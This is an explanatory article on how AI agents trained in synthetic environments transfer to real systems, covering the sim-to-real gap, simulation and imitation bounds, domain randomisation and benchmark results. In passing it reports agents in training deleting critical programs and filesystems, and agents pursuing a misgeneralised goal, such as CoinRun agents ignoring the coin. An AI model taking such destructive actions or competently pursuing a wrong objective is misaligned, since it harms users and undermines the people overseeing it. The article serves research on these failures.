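# AI agents trained only in synthetic environments: how well they generalise, how reliable they stay, and how they fail after deployment

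## What is a synthetic environment, and which agents are trained only in one?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. Some agents control robots, while others, built on large language models, fix software, operate websites or answer customers. Many are trained in a synthetic environment, an artificial setting built for training or testing that imitates a real system, so that the agent can act without affecting the real one. For example, a robot arm might practise in a physics simulator, and a shopping assistant on a copy of a shop. When developers then connect the agent to real motors, accounts and people, it may succeed less often than it did in the synthetic environment. Roboticists call this shortfall the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*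 that builders of language-model agents have run into the same problem and are treating it as a new one.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's support desk uses a language-model agent with tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending messages. The agent reads the complaint and calls the lookup tool, and the shop's database returns an order for one £34 kettle, delivered nine days ago. The agent checks the order against the returns rules in its instructions, calls the refund tool with the order number and amount, reads the confirmation, and tells the customer the money is on its way.

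Everything the agent reads here (the complaint, the order record, the confirmation) is an observation. Its tool calls and messages are actions. A transition is the change that an action causes in the environment; the refund call, for example, adds a refund to the database. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, and a verifier is the program or model that assigns it. A verifier could compare the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, and give 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language-model agent, the model's weights encode this rule. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt.

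The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step t the environment has a state s_t that the agent never sees in full. The support agent, for example, does not know whether the warehouse has logged the same complaint, or whether the customer is lying. The agent gets an observation o_t and must act on the history h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t), where a stands for actions and r for rewards. Its policy π assigns a probability π(a_t | h_t) to each possible action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γ^k r_{t+k}], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. In the refund case every reward is zero until the last step, so the final reward is the only training signal.

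### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. Developers collect trajectories in which the refund went well and adjust the model's weights to make the recorded actions more probable. Another model often produces the examples, and developers then filter them. For *MintAct*, Apple's report on agents that operate phones, desktops and websites from screenshots, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt web tasks and a second judge the results, and kept about 51,700 successful trajectories. This method needs only one good example per task, but its weakness is that the agent never sees the consequences of its own mistakes.

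In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a verifier gives the attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each against the others. The advantage of attempt i is (r_i − μ)/σ, where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (the full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to keep the division stable). If two of eight refund attempts succeed, μ is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the environment-building business for the research organisation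 Epoch AI. They were told that developers want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent and may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent.

### Why developers simulate

A developer can have an agent process the same refund for a cracked kettle eight times in a copy of a shop, but not in a real one, because the developer can reset the copy's database before each attempt and run the verifier on it afterwards. This is probably the most fundamental reason for simulation, since comparing the attempts in a group makes sense only if they all start from the same state.

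Safety is another reason to train agents in synthetic environments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly released models, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its agents in training have deleted critical programs, broken system files and removed the whole filesystem. In a disposable container, the only loss is one failed attempt. Scale is also a reason. Apple's team ran more than 200 virtual desktops and more than 100 emulated phones at once, and DeepSeek needed millions of concurrent sandboxes. Li and colleagues also cite privacy, because a real system would expose people's data.

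Synthetic environments can also save money, because a developer pays for the environment and its tasks once, whereas a live service may charge for every call. The initial cost can still be high. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, puts a cloned website at about $20,000. Barber and Denain were told that a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging application Slack costs around $300,000, and that a typical task with its grader costs $200 to $2,000.

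### What each kind of environment leaves out

Physics simulators compute how a robot and the objects around it move. Liu and colleagues list the usual omissions. The simulator may give the policy the exact state of the world, whereas a real camera gives a partial, noisy and delayed view. Simulated motors carry out commands almost perfectly and without delay, and the equations of motion are incomplete. Engineers often vary the simulator's properties during training, a method called domain randomisation, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range seen.

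Cloned websites and applications serve the same purpose for agents that click and type. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and Excel, the last of which might support hundreds of different tasks. Some clones are recordings. For one of the sources that Apple's team used, developers capture the traffic of a real browsing session, strip out timestamps and session identifiers, and replay the pages without a network connection. The replay is the same every time, so the agent never encounters slow connections, bot detection or pages that have changed since the recording. Hand-built clones have cruder faults. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website". Emulated phones and virtual desktops are more realistic because they run a real operating system, but the accounts and files on them are fake.

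Code-generating models can also write environments from scratch. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek sets out the procedure:

1. Given a category such as trip planning, an agent gathers data from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools as functions that read the database.
3. It proposes a simple task together with a solution program, which may reach the data only through the tools, and a verification program that must accept the solution.
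4. It makes the task harder step by step, rewriting both programs and adding tools where the existing ones no longer suffice.

DeepSeek then discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a similar open pipeline with 1,000 environments. DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve and easy to verify, which is sensible for training but excludes the large part of office work for which nobody can write a checking program. The tools also fail only in the ways that the generating model wrote into them.

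In other environments, a language model replaces the database. It reads each tool call and invents a plausible reply, as in the training system DreamGym. Such an environment can cover almost any domain without new code, but a second lookup of the kettle order may return a different price from the first. Li and colleagues see the choice between coded and invented environments as a trade-off between engineering reliability and unlimited variety.

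Simulated users are language models that play the customer or colleague the agent talks to. They are used in testing as much as in training. When DeepSeek tested V3.2 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, V3.2 also played the customers. As the agent, it scored 63.8 on airline tasks, 81.1 on retail and 96.2 on telecoms. A simulated customer played by the same model as the agent phrases things much as the agent would, which a real customer may not do.

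### Three meanings of "only synthetic"

In the strictest sense, an agent is trained only in a synthetic environment if its network starts from random weights and every observation in its training comes from a simulator. A robot controller can meet this standard, but in practice a language-model agent cannot, because its model was first trained on text that people wrote.

In a looser sense, an agent trained only in a synthetic environment can be a language model pre-trained on human text, provided that all its training as an agent was synthetic. The pre-training text will already have covered what a refund is and roughly what a shop's website looks like. If the model later copes with a real shop, the pre-training may be as responsible as the simulator. The clearest published cases are experiments rather than products. DeepSeek took a fine-tuned version of V3.2 and applied reinforcement learning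 on its synthesised general tasks alone. Gao and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, using artificial phones and desktops. Even in these cases, the label covers only the stage that the experimenters ran, because both models had already been through instruction training and DeepSeek's had also been trained on examples of tool use.

Mixed training combines synthetic environments with live services or records of real use. Most released models whose developers describe their training methods were trained this way, and the mixtures differ a good deal.

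### Where the large developers stand

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gives one of the fullest accounts of synthetic environments. It describes an agent that searches the web and writes up its findings, and it distinguishes three settings. In the "prior world" environment, the model gets a task and a list of tools but no replies or other feedback, and produces trajectories from what it already knows. This costs nothing and never breaks. In the simulated environment, local search tools run over a 2024 copy of Wikipedia. The real environment is the live web, which the agent reaches through search, page visits, Google Scholar, a file reader and a Python interpreter. An intermediate stage between pre-training and fine-tuning drew mainly on trajectories from the first two settings. The team then tested its reinforcement-learning methods on the Wikipedia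 copy and did the final training in the real environment.

Tongyi DeepResearch is therefore a case of mixed training, though its questions were all synthetic, even when the agent used the real web. The team also shielded the agent from most of the web's failures so that outages wouldn't corrupt the training data. A layer between the agent and its tools cached results, retried calls that had timed out, and switched to a backup search service when the main one failed.

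DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained in a mix of real and synthetic environments. By DeepSeek's count, its agent training used 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 5,908 code-interpreter tasks in environments that the company labels real, plus the 4,417 general tasks in synthesised ones. About 5 per cent of the tasks therefore had environments that were synthetic by DeepSeek's definition. In the environments labelled real, the search agent queried live search services, but the coding agent worked on containerised copies of public repositories, and no user depended on the code in those copies. None of the prompts came from user interactions.

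The company's newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, still trains in synthetic environments, but DeepSeek now draws on real use to build them. Staff and outside partners used the model in their daily work and volunteered their interaction data. DeepSeek built mock versions of the tools that appeared in this data, copying their input formats, outputs and constraints, and reconstructed situations in which the model had failed so that it could train on them. Coding environments came from employees' and partners' sessions and from public repositories. Because DeepSeek left the training algorithm unchanged, it attributes essentially all of the gains in this phase of training to better synthesised data and environments.

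Apple also used mixed training for its finished MintAct models, combining public datasets of screens and actions with emulators, replayed websites and websites written by a coding agent.

Other developers are harder to classify. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model of about 250 billion parameters, does not cover the data composition of its first two post-training stages, so readers cannot tell how much of the mix was synthetic. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of cloned sites for the training and development of ChatGPT Agent, and Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news story that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Spending on that scale makes it very likely that synthetic environments matter to both companies, but without knowing what else went into the training, we cannot tell which of the three meanings applies.

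### Measuring the gap

Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s is the agent's score in the synthetic environment and ψ_r its score on the same measure in real conditions. If the support agent settles 90 per cent of simulated refund requests correctly and 70 per cent of real ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues trace it to differences in the four elements of the refund example: observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

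A gap of zero can mean that the agent fails everywhere. If the real requests are also harder than the simulated ones, the gap combines the effect of that difficulty with the effect of moving to a real environment. ψ_r is the harder term to measure because it requires real accounts, real money and often real people, in an environment that can't be reset and has no ready-made verifier. Researchers therefore often report something easier to measure, and the strength of their evidence depends on where they obtained it.

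| Level of evidence | Test for the refund agent | What success adds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic tasks | New requests in the artificial shop used for training | The agent did more than memorise its training tasks |
| Independent simulated benchmark | Another team's artificial shop, with other tools | The skill survives a change of simulator |
| Live service | A working shop, with requests that researchers wrote | The skill survives real software, with its delays and errors |
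| Production use | A working shop, with customers' own requests | The agent copes with the people and problems that actually turn up |

Published labels do not always match these levels. After Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on artificial phones and desktops, its score rose from 47.6 to 60.3 on AndroidWorld and from 33.9 to 38.6 on OSWorld-Verified. They describe this as transfer to "real benchmarks". Both results belong with the independent simulated benchmarks, because AndroidWorld runs on an emulated phone, OSWorld runs on a virtual desktop inside a container, and neither was used in the training.

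The same holds for two common test sites: WebShop, a simulated online store, and WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that imitate a shop, a forum and similar services. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains and tests agents in five environments, including WebShop and a grid world called BabyAI, so an environment used for testing in one study can be used for training in another. An agent that learns in code-written environments and then gains ten points on WebArena has shown that its skill does not depend on the quirks of one generator. But it has still not encountered a bot check, a redesigned page or a payment that fails halfway. Simulators tend to share such omissions because their builders all want clean resets and stable replies, and testing in a second simulator with the same omissions cannot show how the agent would handle what is missing. A WebArena score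 also cannot be used as ψ_r in the formula, because subtracting it from the training score gives the gap between two simulations.

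## Why would an agent that succeeds in training fail in real conditions?

Before language-model agents existed, reinforcement-learning theorists had worked out much of the explanation for the sim-to-real gap, the fall in an agent's score when it moves from simulation to real conditions. The real system may respond differently from the simulated one. An agent that learned by imitation may drift into situations that its examples never covered. Several different rules may also earn the same reward in the simulator, so training does not determine which one the agent learns.

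### How small simulator errors add up

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on efficient exploration. It limits how far the expected return of one policy can differ between two environments that share their states and actions but differ slightly in their responses and rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a form equivalent to

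|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

V is the policy's return in the real environment and V̂ is its return in the simulated one, with every reward between 0 and 1. γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward between the two environments, including any difference caused by a faulty verifier. ε is the largest difference in their responses, measured as total variation, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If a real shop's lookup tool times out once in 1,000 calls and the simulated tool never does, but the two match otherwise, the total variation for that call is 0.001.

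The formula gives a loose bound when rewards far in the future still count. With γ = 0.999, ε = 0.001 and no error in the rewards, it allows a difference of 999, almost as large as the largest possible return of 1,000. Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to the standard proof, which adds new error at every step even after the accumulated error exceeds the total probability of 1. Their bound, the tightest possible without further assumptions, allows a difference of about 500.

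The same method gives a simpler result for a task like the refund of the cracked kettle, where the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end:

1. Define the overlap of two distributions as the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation, so after one response it is at least 1 − ε.
2. Let the same policy act in both environments, and suppose that ε limits the difference in every state. (The state must include the history, because the policy depends on it.) Each further step then preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, which leaves at least (1 − ε)^H after H steps.
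3. Success is an event in the final state, and the probability of an event can differ by no more than 1 minus the overlap. The two success rates therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

For ε = 0.001, this limit is about 0.10 at 100 steps and 0.63 at 1,000 steps. An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks in the simulator could drop to roughly 80 per cent on the real system if the tasks take 100 steps, and to 27 per cent if they take 1,000.

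These figures describe the worst case. Lobel and Parr reach their bound with an example in which the agent earns a reward at every step forever in one environment, while in the other each step has a probability ε of dropping it into a state with no reward and no exit. Every mismatch in that example is fatal, but most unexpected responses would not permanently ruin the support agent's refund. The agent can retry a lookup that has timed out, and a differently worded confirmation changes nothing. If one mismatch in ten is fatal and the others are harmless, the limit at 1,000 steps falls from 0.63 to about 0.10. Some mismatches help, as when a real customer explains the problem more clearly than the simulated ones did. The shape of the curve also corresponds to a constant risk per step, which a real task may not have.

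Total variation can also exaggerate a harmless difference, because it doesn't measure how different two responses are. If every real order record has a field that the simulated records lack, the responses never match, so ε is 1 and the bound permits any outcome, even though the agent may ignore the field. To get a useful number, an engineer must decide which differences matter and treat responses that differ only in other ways as identical. That decision depends on what the policy reacts to, so it can't be made by inspecting the simulator alone.

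The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A developer may also want to know how much better an agent trained on the real system would have performed. Lobel and Parr show that this gap is at most twice the lemma's bound, provided training found the best policy for the simulator. The bound doubles because the simulated score may be too high for the policy that training selected and too low for the policy that is best in the real system. In the 100-step example, the trained agent could therefore be up to 19 percentage points worse than the best possible agent.

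### Drifting away from the examples

Suppose the support agent learned by supervised fine-tuning, from trajectories in which every order number was correct. If it mistypes a digit, the database returns a message that the order does not exist. If none of the examples includes this message, the agent has no demonstrated action to copy, and its next action is more likely to be wrong than the last one. A second mistake takes it further from the situations in its training data.

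Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the imitating policy π choose a different action from the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Over T steps, the total costs J then satisfy

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In a task of T steps, an agent has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The average number of bad steps can therefore be as high as about εT². With an error rate of 0.001, this limit is 10 bad steps in a task of 100 steps, and all 1,000 in a task of 1,000. An ordinary classifier with the same error rate, whose mistakes do not affect its later inputs, would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 predictions and 1 in 1,000.

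Some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes the input for the next. By the formula quoted there, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions. When only the final result counts, as in the refund example, the loss grows more slowly. The imitator behaves exactly like the expert until its first mistake, and the probability of making any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. At 100 steps, the imitator loses at most 10 percentage points, about the same as the limit for simulator error.

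Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. It trains a policy on the expert's trajectories, runs that policy, and records which action the expert would take in each situation the policy reached. It then adds these answers to the training data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. This gives the agent examples of what to do after its own mistakes. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

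The guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on the situations that the learner itself visits. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. A support agent that opens the wrong order can go back and open the right one, but if it sends money to the wrong account, even an expert may be unable to recover it. In the worst case, u grows with T and the improvement disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, having an expert answer questions during training gives no improvement over plain imitation.

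Reinforcement learning deals with part of this problem differently, by having the agent practise in situations that its own actions have produced. But those situations are still simulated. If the lookup tool never times out in training, the first real timeout puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation that it did not cause, and its skill at correcting its own mistakes may not help much.

### Rules that training cannot tell apart

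A policy that makes no mistakes in training may still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose that in every simulated complaint, the broken item happens to be the customer's most recent purchase. A policy that refunds the latest order then earns the same reward as one that refunds the item described. But if a real customer buys a kettle and then a toaster, and reports that the kettle is broken, the first policy refunds the toaster. This problem is called underspecification. Several rules fit the training data but give different results elsewhere, and the intended rule earns no more reward than the others.

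The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of generated levels but always put the coin at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

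Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but appears to pursue a different objective from the one the reward described. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. It also differs from reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it in testing. Goal misgeneralisation can do more harm than a capability failure because the agent competently pursues the wrong objective.

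A further test showed how hard it is to infer from behaviour what an agent has learned. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" would look the same in an ordinary level, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had always been, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

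More varied training helped only when it weakened the link between the goal and its usual location. The obstacles and layouts in CoinRun already differed from level to level, but the coin was always at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. When another team repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Variation helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around it. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable clue.

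The early CoinRun result shows that a correct reward and thousands of varied levels aren't enough by themselves to ensure that an agent learns the correct goal. It came from networks that learned a video game from its pixels, so it cannot show how often a modern language model would make the same kind of error. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal when it continued to learn in the changed levels without reward information. Unlike an agent trained only in a simulator, that agent had access to the test conditions.

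### Uncertainty that the simulator hides

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even when an agent learns the best behaviour for its training environments, that behaviour can be wrong for new ones. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters live. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. If its map-reading then succeeds in only 80 per cent of new zoos, the robot would have done better to look through the windows.

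The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed by the usual definition. But the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read a new one, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating each new episode as a draw from all the environments consistent with the training data. The agent does not know which one it has drawn. They prove that the policy with the best expected result under this uncertainty generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

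In their experiment with pictures of clothing, an agent had to name the item shown. It lost one point for each wrong guess and could guess again until it was right. A standard algorithm learned to give the same answer every time it saw a given picture. It lost no points in training because its first answer was always right, but when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the wrong answer indefinitely. If it is wrong about one new picture in ten and the discount factor γ is 0.99, repeating a wrong guess forever loses 100 points, so the average loss is 10 points per picture. An agent that crossed off each failed guess would have had the same training score but would lose at most 0.9 points per new picture on average, because there are only ten labels.

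By the same reasoning, training in a simulator could make an agent less cautious. Suppose the support agent's refund tool never fails in the artificial shop. Checking that a refund has gone through then never changes the outcome. If the developers also penalise long attempts, the check lowers the reward, so training would discourage it, even though it would be worthwhile in a real shop with an unreliable payment service.

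Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training four linked policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and combining them. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's. The new levels came from the same games, so the experiment supports the argument about limited variety but does not test the move to a live system. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) still names poor generalisation beyond the training environments as the primary obstacle to real-world use.

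### When theory supports transfer

The simulation lemma also implies that an agent loses little performance on leaving the simulator when the number of steps multiplied by the error per step is small. Over ten steps with an ε of 0.001, its success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, whatever policy it has learned.

Domain randomisation has a guarantee that does not require any single simulator to be accurate. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, represent the simulator as a set of M environments. In robotics, these might differ in friction or in the damping of a joint. Each training episode uses one of them at random, and the policy is not told which. Real conditions correspond to one member of the set. Chen and colleagues then ask how much less reward the trained policy earns in the real environment than the best possible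 policy would earn there. (They call this the sim-to-real gap, but it compares two policies in one environment, not one policy in two.)

With a finite set, and at most one unit of reward per step, they prove that over H steps the shortfall is at most of the order of

D√(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the total loss grows with the square root of H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. If the environments also differ clearly enough for the agent to tell them apart, the loss grows only with about the cube of log H.

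The guarantee, like Ghosh and colleagues' argument, depends on memory, which lets a policy work out which environment it is in. A robot might push a block, notice how far it slides, and choose its grip accordingly. Chen and colleagues first construct a policy that learns about its surroundings as it acts, and show that it loses at most some amount C in any environment of the set. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average performance, so its average loss cannot exceed C either. It can therefore lose at most M × C in any one of the M environments, including the real one.

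The proof needs several assumptions:

- The set of simulated environments includes the real one.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps. Without this, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as it can be.
- The policy uses the history, and training finds the best such policy for the whole set.
- If the set is infinite, the randomiser has a reasonable chance of drawing an environment close to the real one, and small changes in the environment cause only small changes in the policy's return. The bound contains a division by that chance, so if only one draw in a million is close enough, the main term is a million times larger.

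### Do those assumptions hold for language-model agents?

Memory is the easiest condition to meet, because a language-model agent already acts on its history, at least until that history outgrows its context window. The agent may also identify its surroundings more easily than a robot can. A single error message can reveal which version of a program is running, whereas a robot must infer friction from noisy movements. But this helps only if the training environments differed in ways that rewarded attention to such messages.

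Ensuring that the simulated set includes the real environment is much harder for software than for physical environments. An engineer who does not know a floor's friction can still choose a range that almost certainly contains it, but software has no comparable parameter. A shop may redesign its returns page, or two of its databases may disagree about an order, and varying the settings of an existing simulator would not produce either situation. Liu and colleagues propose varying timeout rates, returning incomplete data and adding misleading tools during testing, and recommend domain randomisation for agents more generally. This would enlarge the set, but only with kinds of failure that somebody had thought of.

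The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other fails for much of the work people want agents to do. It mostly holds for reading web pages, since the agent can always go back, but not for sending an email, paying a refund or deleting a file without a backup. A synthetic environment can undo all of these actions by resetting between attempts, but the theorem concerns what the agent can reach within one attempt. The guarantee is therefore missing where a mistake would do the most harm. Irreversible actions also remove the advantage of DAgger.

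Training also fails to produce the optimal policy, partly because developers drop tasks that a model always fails or usually passes. Dropping these tasks is a sensible way to save resources, but a theorem about the optimal policy does not apply to the resulting policy.

Small changes in software can also have large effects. Renaming one field can make every later tool call fail, whereas a slightly slippery floor makes a robot only slightly less accurate. Developers could try to avoid the smoothness condition by treating their environments as a finite set, but both bounds for finite sets contain M³, where M is the number of environments. For 1,000 environments, about the size of the open Agent World Model set, M³ is a billion. Leaving aside constants that the theorem does not specify, the bound on the shortfall then drops below the largest possible reward only for tasks of more than a billion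 steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M may be looser than necessary, at least when the environments are easy to tell apart. As it stands, the theorem explains why randomisation can work, but developers cannot use it to certify any particular language-model agent.

These results don't account for pre-training on human text, which may be the best reason to expect language-model agents to do better than the theory implies. Langosco and colleagues argue that when several rules fit the training data, the one an agent learns depends largely on which rules its network and training method favour. A network that starts from random weights has no initial bias towards rules about coins, but a pre-trained language model has already learned what a refund is, and would probably favour "refund the broken item" over "refund the latest order" before its first simulated complaint.

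Even an agent that understands what the customer wants can fail. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which users made requests in different languages but the tools expected English values. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B went from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese.

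## Do software agents trained this way succeed outside their training environments?

Software agents trained in artificial settings succeed outside them to a limited extent. After such training, language-model agents have scored higher in other settings, with gains ranging from under one percentage point to more than 20. But the other setting was usually also a simulation, and some teams built their training setting to imitate the benchmark they later used as the test. In three of six recent studies, researchers ran their agents on live services, though in one of those they did so only in part. In the most informative of the three, from Microsoft, training on copies of four websites raised an agent's success rate on the original sites from 73.4 to 83.4 per cent.

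### Environments that a language model invents

An agent that trains in DreamGym, a system from Meta, never touches a website or a database. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replaced both with an "experience model", a language model that predicts how the environment would respond. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as a click on a product.
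2. The system finds a few similar moments in a store of past trajectories and passes them to the experience model, along with the task and the history of the attempt.
3. The experience model writes out its reasoning about what the action would cause.
4. It produces the next state as a short text, for example a list of the buttons and links on a page, and a reward. The reward is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

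Chen and colleagues trained the experience model on recorded trajectories from public benchmarks. They had a language model explain why each action led to its result, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reproduce both the explanation and the next state. The experience model also writes new training tasks by varying those on which the agent's rewards differ most between attempts. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The agent therefore gets more and more tasks of medium difficulty.

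The main test ran three small models on WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of the self-hosted WebArena sites. The conventional methods in the comparison were two kinds of imitation from recorded trajectories and two kinds of reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself. Where the table gives two scores, each comes from a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training method (success rate on WebArena-Lite, %) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
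|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional method | 7.3 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| DreamGym, no interaction with the benchmark | 13.3 and 14.5 | 9.1 and 10.9 | 12.7 and 10.0 |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 transitions in the benchmark | 13.9 and 13.3 | 9.7 and 10.9 | 11.2 and 13.9 |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues write that DreamGym beats all baselines on WebArena by over 30 per cent, but in their discussion of the results they describe success rates above 30 per cent. No agent in their table came close to that rate. "Over 30 per cent" is correct only as a relative gain, which ranged from 37 to 99 per cent over the best conventional method. The absolute gain was 3 to 7 percentage points, and the agents still failed at least 85 per cent of the tasks.

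On two easier benchmarks, training in DreamGym worked roughly as well as 80,000 transitions of direct practice. In WebShop, a simulated shop, DreamGym agents scored between 6.1 points below and 2.2 points above agents trained in the shop itself. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they scored lower in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 8.8 points. DreamGym-S2R (for "sim-to-real"), which adds a short period of direct practice, beat conventional reinforcement learning in nine of the twelve comparisons on these two benchmarks, with a sixteenth of the direct-practice transitions. On WebArena-Lite, the added practice raised three scores, lowered two and left one unchanged.

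The word "real" in that name could mislead, because WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena are all simulations. The agents also started with some information about them, because the experience model had learned from recordings of the kind of environment it imitated. DreamGym therefore shows that a learned imitation of a benchmark can stand in for much of the benchmark. A smaller experiment is more informative about transfer. Agents trained on tasks derived from WebShop did better on WebArena than models fine-tuned on WebArena trajectories, but agents trained on web tasks did much worse when moved to ALFWorld's household environment.

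*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Simia, a method that creates training data without a specially trained simulator. It gives an off-the-shelf model (OpenAI's GPT-5 or o4-mini) one example trajectory, a list of tools and the rules of the domain. The model then writes a complete new trajectory in a single pass, including the customer's request, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the database's replies. No program executes the calls. A rule-based filter repairs malformed calls and discards trajectories that use tools not on the list, but it can't check whether the replies are correct because there is no database to compare them with.

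Li and colleagues generated 90,000 synthetic trajectories from about 5,000 examples and used the synthetic ones for supervised fine-tuning. After this training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved its score from 23.8 to 49.3 per cent on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The larger Qwen2.5-32B improved from 36.9 to 58.9 per cent, passing the 54.2 per cent scored by GPT-4o, an older and much larger OpenAI model.

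The 5,000 examples came from the same airline and retail domains as the test, so they account for part of this gain. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the examples alone, it scored 35.7, a gain nearly half as large as the full 25.5 points. On a second group of tests, which covered operating-system commands, WebShop and web browsing, the original examples raised the same model's score from 32.8 to 40.6, and adding the invented trajectories raised it only two more points.

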